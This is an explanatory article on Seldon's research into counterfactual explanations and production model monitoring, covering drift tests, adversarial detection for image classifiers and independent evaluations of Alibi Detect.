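IM2 scores also depend on the scale of the pixel values. Some researchers store black as 0 and white as 1, while others, including Van Looveren and Klaise, use −0.5 and 0.5. IM2 divides by the sum of the absolute pixel values, and a black pixel adds nothing to that sum on the first scale but 0.5 on the second. Most of an MNIST image is black, so the second scale makes the divisor several times larger and the score several times smaller for the same image.

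Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactuals on both scales, training new autoencoders and classifiers for each. The prototype method's IM2 was 0.53 (times 100) on the scale from −0.5 to 0.5 and 1.94 on the scale from 0 to 1. The generative method did better on both, scoring 0.17 and 1.47 (lower is better), but someone who compared its 1.47 with the prototype method's 0.53 would wrongly conclude that the prototype method was better. Readers could easily make this mistake with published results. A paper by Mahajan and colleagues used the scale from 0 to 1 and reported IM2 scores about ten times those in the 2019 paper, and Hvilshøj and colleagues think the scale is part of the reason.

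The scale also affects the second classifier's results. On the scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with the gradient method's counterfactuals fell from 73.38% to 48.25%, while its agreement with the prototype method's barely changed, at 38.53%. The gradient method still scored higher, but by much less, so the order of the two methods deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

Other researchers had already criticised IM2. According to Hvilshøj and colleagues, Schut and colleagues showed that it fails to identify images from outside the training distribution, although it was designed to do nearly that. Mahajan and colleagues proposed reporting the numerator and denominator of each fraction separately, so that readers can see whether a good score comes from a good reconstruction or a large denominator.

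Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend combining a measure of realism with a check by other classifiers, because a method that gets an undeserved good score on one is likely to do badly on the other. The two recent benchmarks use other measures, which estimate how probable a counterfactual is under a model of the data. CEL's list of metrics on PyPI includes neither IM1 nor IM2. The probability estimates avoid the dark-image problem but depend on how well the model fits the data. None of the three tests measured whether people found the counterfactuals realistic or helpful for understanding a decision.

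### Learning to generate counterfactuals

Seldon's own researchers soon objected to searching for each counterfactual separately. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) wrote that this made most earlier methods impractical for large datasets. They proposed training a neural network once to produce counterfactuals directly. Robert-Florian Samoilescu did the work as an intern at the company.

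Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying things and receiving rewards. It first trains an autoencoder on the data and then freezes it. After that it trains two more networks, the actor and the critic, by repeating these steps:

1. Take a batch of inputs, and choose a random target class and random restrictions on the features for each.
2. The actor receives the encoded input, the model's prediction, the target and the restrictions. It proposes a new encoding, to which the program adds some random noise so that it tries different possibilities.
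3. The decoder turns the encoding into an ordinary input, and the program adjusts this to satisfy the restrictions.
4. The model classifies the result. The reward is 1 if it predicts the target class and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The critic learns to predict the reward, and the actor learns to propose encodings for which the critic predicts a high one.

The critic allows this method to work with any classifier, including the decision trees that CounterfactualProto can't explain. A decision tree has no useful gradient, so the actor can't learn from the tree how to change its proposals. Instead, it learns from the gradient of the critic, a neural network that imitates the tree's predictions.

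The actor minimises

$$-Q(z_{\text{cf}})+\lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}}+\lambda_c\lVert z_{\text{cf}}-\mathrm{ENC}(x_{\text{cf}})\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_{\text{cf}}$ is the proposed encoding, $x_{\text{cf}}$ is the counterfactual decoded from it and $Q$ is the reward that the critic predicts. The sparsity term penalises changes to the features. The last term encodes the counterfactual again and compares the result with the proposal. If the two differ, the decoder has probably produced something unlike the data it learned from. There is no class prototype in this loss. Plausibility comes from the autoencoder, and from the requirement that the model should recognise the target class.

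The restrictions let users hold features fixed, which CounterfactualProto still does not allow. For a numerical feature, the actor receives the largest allowed decrease and increase as fractions of the feature's range. If ages in the data run from 10 to 60, letting age rise by up to five years means an increase of 0.1 and a decrease of 0. For a categorical feature, the actor receives a list of allowed values. In one example, the model predicts an income of at most $50,000 for a 40-year-old man with a high school education who works in sales. With his race, sex, marital status and working hours fixed, the counterfactual gives him a master's degree and a white-collar job.

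Samoilescu and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets and five kinds of classifier, including decision trees and random forests. The counterfactuals reached the target class in 98% to 99% of cases on four of the datasets and in 87% on the fifth, which has seven types of forest cover to predict. The network always gives the same single counterfactual for the same input and restrictions, so a user whose counterfactual fails can only try different restrictions.

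They compared the new method with three others that also work without gradients. The prototype method was not one of them, so these experiments do not show how much the new method improves on it. The simplest of the three searches for the nearest training example that the model already puts in the target class. It reached the target in every case on four datasets and in 91% of cases on the census data, where some features had to stay fixed.

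Samoilescu and colleagues write that their counterfactuals were significantly sparser than these nearest examples on every dataset. Their figures support this for numerical features, but for categorical features the two methods were nearly equal on data from a Portuguese bank, at 0.23 and 0.22. The new method's counterfactuals were also not always more realistic. The nearest examples are real data, so it is unsurprising that they were much closer to the real data for one of the two census classes, scoring 0.13 against 0.43 on the paper's statistical measure, where lower is better.

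The clearest gain is in speed. The trained network produced up to 1,000 counterfactuals in a few seconds, while the other methods were allowed up to ten seconds for each one. That time excludes training, which requires an autoencoder for every dataset and repeated calls to the model. Training makes sense for a bank that explains thousands of decisions by the same model, but much less for someone who wants to check a handful. The actor is also trained on one particular model's predictions, so a company that replaces its model would probably have to train the actor again.

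The method works on images too, though there the autoencoder limits the quality of the results. Alibi Explain offers it alongside CounterfactualProto.

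## The 2020 paper: monitoring and explaining models in production

Counterfactuals explain one prediction at a time, so a company can't use them to check whether its model still works. Klaise and colleagues covered both problems in a short overview for a 2020 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. They describe four tasks that begin when a model goes live: measuring its performance, tracking the incoming data, detecting outliers and drift, and explaining predictions. They recommend existing methods for these tasks and two ways of arranging the software. They didn't compare the methods experimentally, so the evidence for their advice has to come from other papers, many of them published later.

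### Performance and incoming data

A company measures a live model's performance by comparing the model's predictions with labels, which are the correct answers. In online advertising, labels arrive almost immediately, because a user either clicks or doesn't. Labels for medical images are slow and expensive to get, because specialists have to study each image and may disagree.

When labels do arrive, a customer can send them to Seldon Core, which updates metrics such as accuracy. A deployed model is static, so the system can handle more traffic by starting identical copies of it. A running metric is harder to copy because it is stateful, meaning each new value depends on the last. If the metrics component is copied, each copy counts only some of the predictions. Suppose three copies have recorded 90 correct predictions out of 100, 40 out of 50 and 5 out of 10. The average of their accuracies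 is 73%, but the model was right 135 times out of 160, which is 84%. The system has to pool the counts, and the total is wrong if one copy restarts and loses its count.

The company also has to choose the period over which to average the metric. An average over the model's whole life barely changes if the model began to fail yesterday, while an average over one hour can vary a lot by chance. Someone who knows the application then has to decide how low the metric may fall before it triggers an alert.

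If labels come late or never, Klaise and colleagues recommend tracking the inputs and predictions as a proxy for performance. A program can keep running averages and histograms of numerical features and count how often each category appears. This takes little computation, but it treats each feature separately. If large loans used to go to people with high incomes and now go to people with low ones, the histograms of loan size and income may both stay the same. Metrics that cover several features at once would show the change, but keeping them up to date takes a lot of computation.

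### Outliers and drift

An outlier detector flags individual inputs whose predictions the company should not act on. Klaise and colleagues say outlier detection is far from solved for natural images and noisy time series. Some detectors estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones, but they cite studies in which these estimates were higher for images from outside the training distribution than for images from within it. Companies also rarely have enough labelled outliers to check a detector.

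Drift detection compares groups of inputs. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the labels does not. For example, a bank may get more young applicants, who repay as reliably as young applicants did before. In label shift, a class becomes more or less common but its members look the same as before. This happens when a disease spreads without changing its symptoms.

The drift test that the paper describes has three steps:

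1. Compress the inputs if they have many features, as images do. An encoder can do this, even one with random weights, or the program can use the model's own predictions in place of the inputs. This advice comes from a 2019 comparison by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton.
2. Compare a sample of the training data with a sample of recent requests, using either maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for all features together or a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each feature.
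3. Work out how likely such a large difference would be without drift (the p-value), and correct for the number of tests.

MMD relies on a kernel $k$, a function that is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. If $x$ and $x'$ come from the training data and $y$ and $y'$ from recent requests, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

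The squared MMD is large when inputs resemble others in their own sample more than those in the other sample. For example, if the training values are 0 and 1, the recent values are 2 and 3, and the kernel is $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the average similarity within each sample is 0.80, counting each value's similarity to itself. The average between the samples is 0.22, so the squared MMD is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22, or 1.16.

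To get a p-value, the program repeatedly mixes the samples, splits them at random and recalculates the MMD. Four values can be split into two labelled pairs in six ways. Only the original split and the same split with the labels swapped give a result as high as 1.16, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. With only four values, the test can never detect drift at the usual 5% threshold, however far apart the values are.

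The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of each sample that falls below a given value, and finds the largest gap between the two shares across all values. If 30% of applicants in the training data earn less than £25,000 and 18% of recent applicants do, the gap at £25,000 is 12 percentage points. A model with 20 features needs 20 of these tests. If they are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a feature counts as drifted only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to just under 5%, but makes real drift in a single feature harder to detect.

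Correcting for the number of features does not correct for repeating the test over time. A daily test at the 5% significance level still gives about 18 false alarms a year when nothing has changed. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners about monitoring systems. One wanted monitoring that did not cause "alert fatigue", and another said they would be angry if woken at midnight for drift that wasn't there.

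### Where the detectors and the explainer run

The paper's first design runs the detectors separately from the path between a request and its prediction. The model returns its prediction as usual while a logger sends a copy of the request and response to a broker, a program that passes messages to the detectors that need them. A slow detector therefore doesn't keep customers waiting. The system can also add copies of a detector when traffic rises and shut it down completely when there is none.

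The drawback is that an alarm comes after the prediction has gone out. This hardly matters for drift, which the company handles by retraining the model. It matters more for outliers, because a bank that doesn't want to act on a strange application has to delay its decision until the detector finishes.

These detectors need no extra model calls when they test the inputs. When they test the predictions, they can use the logged responses, so the company only has to run the model once over the training sample.

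In the second design, the explainer and the model have separate addresses. When someone asks for an explanation, the explainer sends altered versions of the input to the model's ordinary prediction address and works out an explanation from the predictions it gets back. This design works with any black-box method, and Klaise and colleagues demonstrate it with anchor explanations for tables, text and images.

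Generating an explanation can require many model calls. The version of the prototype method that used the fewest calls averaged 777 per explanation on handwritten digits. At that rate, if customers asked for explanations of just 1% of predictions, the explainer would make almost eight times as many calls as the customers. The paper suggests running the explainer on a duplicate of the model, which protects the live service but requires more hardware. It also recommends combining several kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and the training examples that most influenced a prediction, which requires more computation.

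### Seldon's research on detection

The drift tests were already in Alibi Detect when the paper came out. Seldon's researchers also developed new methods for the library, starting with one against adversarial attacks. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argued that an ordinary autoencoder is a poor defence. If it reproduces an image accurately, it may reproduce the attacker's tiny changes too. They trained theirs to minimise

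$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M(\mathrm{AE}(x))\big)$$

where $M$ gives the model's predicted probabilities and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The reconstruction has to get the same prediction as the original but need not look like it, and a change tailored to one image usually has little effect on a very different one. At run time, a large difference between the two predictions signals an attack, and the prediction on the reconstruction can replace the original one. The detector needs one extra model call per input, for the reconstruction.

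On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a strong attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 93% to zero. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, the new autoencoder restored accuracy to 80%, compared with 17% for an ordinary one. An attacker who knew both could reduce the accuracy of the corrected predictions to almost zero. Detection was less affected, as an attacked photograph still scored higher than an unattacked one about 77% of the time, compared with 93% when the attacker didn't know the defence.

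Vacanti and Van Looveren also tried the score on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. The score averaged 2.9 to 5.9 times higher when the damage made a correct prediction wrong than when it left the prediction unchanged. The 2020 overview cites this result and presents the score as a way to find drift that harms the model, although the test covered only artificial damage to one dataset.

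Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) address repeated false alarms in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*. After every new input, their detector tests a window of the most recent inputs. Successive windows share most of their data, so the test results are correlated and a fixed threshold gives false alarms at an unknown rate. To find better thresholds, the program repeatedly treats a short stretch of the training data as a live stream without drift. At each step, it sets the threshold so that the desired fraction of the streams still running raise an alarm. The thresholds stop changing once new inputs have replaced the entire window.

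The user can then choose the average time between false alarms. In simulations, the actual time was within about 1% of the target, while two earlier detectors were typically off by 15% to 25%. The better calibration did not slow detection. Cobb and colleagues also tested the detector on tissue scans, with a target of one false alarm per 5,000 scans, and without drift it averaged one per 4,949. When the scans began to come from a new hospital, it detected the change after 53 scans on average.

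This guarantee assumes that inputs are independent of one another until the change, which is often untrue. A practitioner interviewed by Shergadwala and colleagues described an app whose use peaked every weekend, and asked how a monitor could tell such a pattern from a real problem. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a method that lets the user specify a context that is allowed to change, such as the time of day. The detector then does not raise an alarm merely because a batch contains only night-time images while the training data also includes daytime ones.

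The method adapts MMD so that it mainly compares inputs with similar contexts, such as night images with other night images. The p-value calculation also has to change, because randomly reshuffling the inputs would mix day and night images. The program therefore estimates how likely each context is to come from the recent data and reassigns each input to the recent data with that probability.

In one experiment, Cobb and Van Looveren grouped photographs into six broad classes and used the model's predictions as the context. The false alarm rate stayed on target even when a batch contained only some of the classes. The method detected real changes in one or two classes more reliably than ordinary MMD, and changes in three or more about equally well. The user has to choose the context carefully, because when it is the model's predictions, a sudden rise in transactions labelled as fraud raises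 no alarm if they look like earlier ones with that label.

Cobb and Van Looveren cite the 2020 overview, alongside two other works, for the general need for systems that detect drift and raise alarms.

### Alibi Detect in independent tests

Alibi Detect works with tables, images, text and time series, and can test either a finished batch of data or a continuing stream. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, 2024) compared it with two other free tools, Evidently AI and NannyML, using air readings from a room whose ventilation system had changed and heat consumption records from a Finnish university building.

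Alibi Detect's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave the right answer for every variable in both cases, judging by plots and averages of the data. Another of its tests, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new, found drift in the first case but missed it in the second. That test also made Alibi Detect the slowest tool, at 9.2 seconds per method on the heat data, compared with less than 0.06 seconds for each of the other tools.

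Müller and colleagues recommended the other two tools over Alibi Detect, mainly because both produce reports and NannyML also shows when drift occurred. Alibi Detect returns a yes or no and draws no charts, but it was the only one of the three that could handle images. The comparison left out streaming tests and tests on several variables together, which are the focus of Seldon's research.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, used Alibi Detect and Evidently to simulate 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features. When people's ages gradually rose by 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days, while MMD with default settings never did. A likely reason is that one census feature runs into the hundreds of thousands and Singh lists no step that rescales the data, so a 20-year change in age would hardly affect the distances between people.

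Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the numbers in the tables are identical with and without it. Without a correction, fourteen independent tests at the 5% significance level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days. The supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised one on fewer than one day in 30, so the software may already have applied a correction.

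Faubel and Schmid (2024), in *MLOps*, interviewed staff at three large industrial companies, all of which listed Seldon among their deployment tools. One also listed a monitoring tool called "library detect", which may be Alibi Detect. Newer versions of Alibi Detect require a commercial licence for production use. Automatic retraining was still at an early stage at these companies, and one data scientist described their monitoring as "very basic".

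### Do drift alarms predict a loss of accuracy?

Klaise and colleagues listed the link between drift measures and model performance among the main open research topics. In the tests by Müller and colleagues, NannyML raised a drift alarm for carbon dioxide in the same week that the occupancy model's accuracy fell below its usual range. When it later raised another alarm for the same variable, accuracy did not fall.

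Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied the question on 14 datasets. Rabanser, whose earlier comparison the 2020 paper relied on, is one of the authors. The models were TabPFN and TabICL, two networks that can make predictions for a new table of data without further training. Seven of the shifts were harmful, meaning that accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven were not. A good monitor raises an alarm for the first group and stays silent for the second. Averaging the published results over each group gives:

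| Monitor | Alarm when harmful | Silence when harmless |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Test on the model's predicted probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

MMD detected most of the harmful shifts, but it also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless ones. In one of these, the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. A test on the model's predictions, which the 2020 paper also recommends, was much better at avoiding false alarms and nearly as good at detecting harmful shifts.

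CALD, the new method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new data while still getting a small set of labelled examples right. These aims conflict more on familiar data than on unfamiliar data, so an unusually low error on the labelled examples triggers the alarm. With TabICL, CALD had the best balance of the four, but with TabPFN it was no better than the much simpler test on predictions. The reported results use learning rates chosen with the help of known shifts, which a company would not have in advance, although a fixed rate gave similar average performance.

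Nguyen and colleagues explain why a monitor of this kind can't be perfect. Accuracy changes when more or less of the data falls where the model makes mistakes, but the monitor reacts to a shift anywhere in the data, so it can raise an alarm when accuracy hasn't changed. It can also miss a drop in accuracy. If a recession makes the same kinds of applicants less likely to repay, the inputs look normal while the predictions get worse, and only labels can reveal the problem.

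Other researchers have tried to monitor harm more directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also uses disagreement between models, and proves that, under certain assumptions, its method detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms on harmless ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that raises an alarm when the model's expected loss rises too far above its normal level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm.

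Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce the observed shift in older data that already has labels, then measure how the model performs on that data. This requires knowing whether the population changed or the software that prepares the data broke. A rise in the number of customers with no recorded income, for example, could mean more unemployed customers or a faulty form. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.
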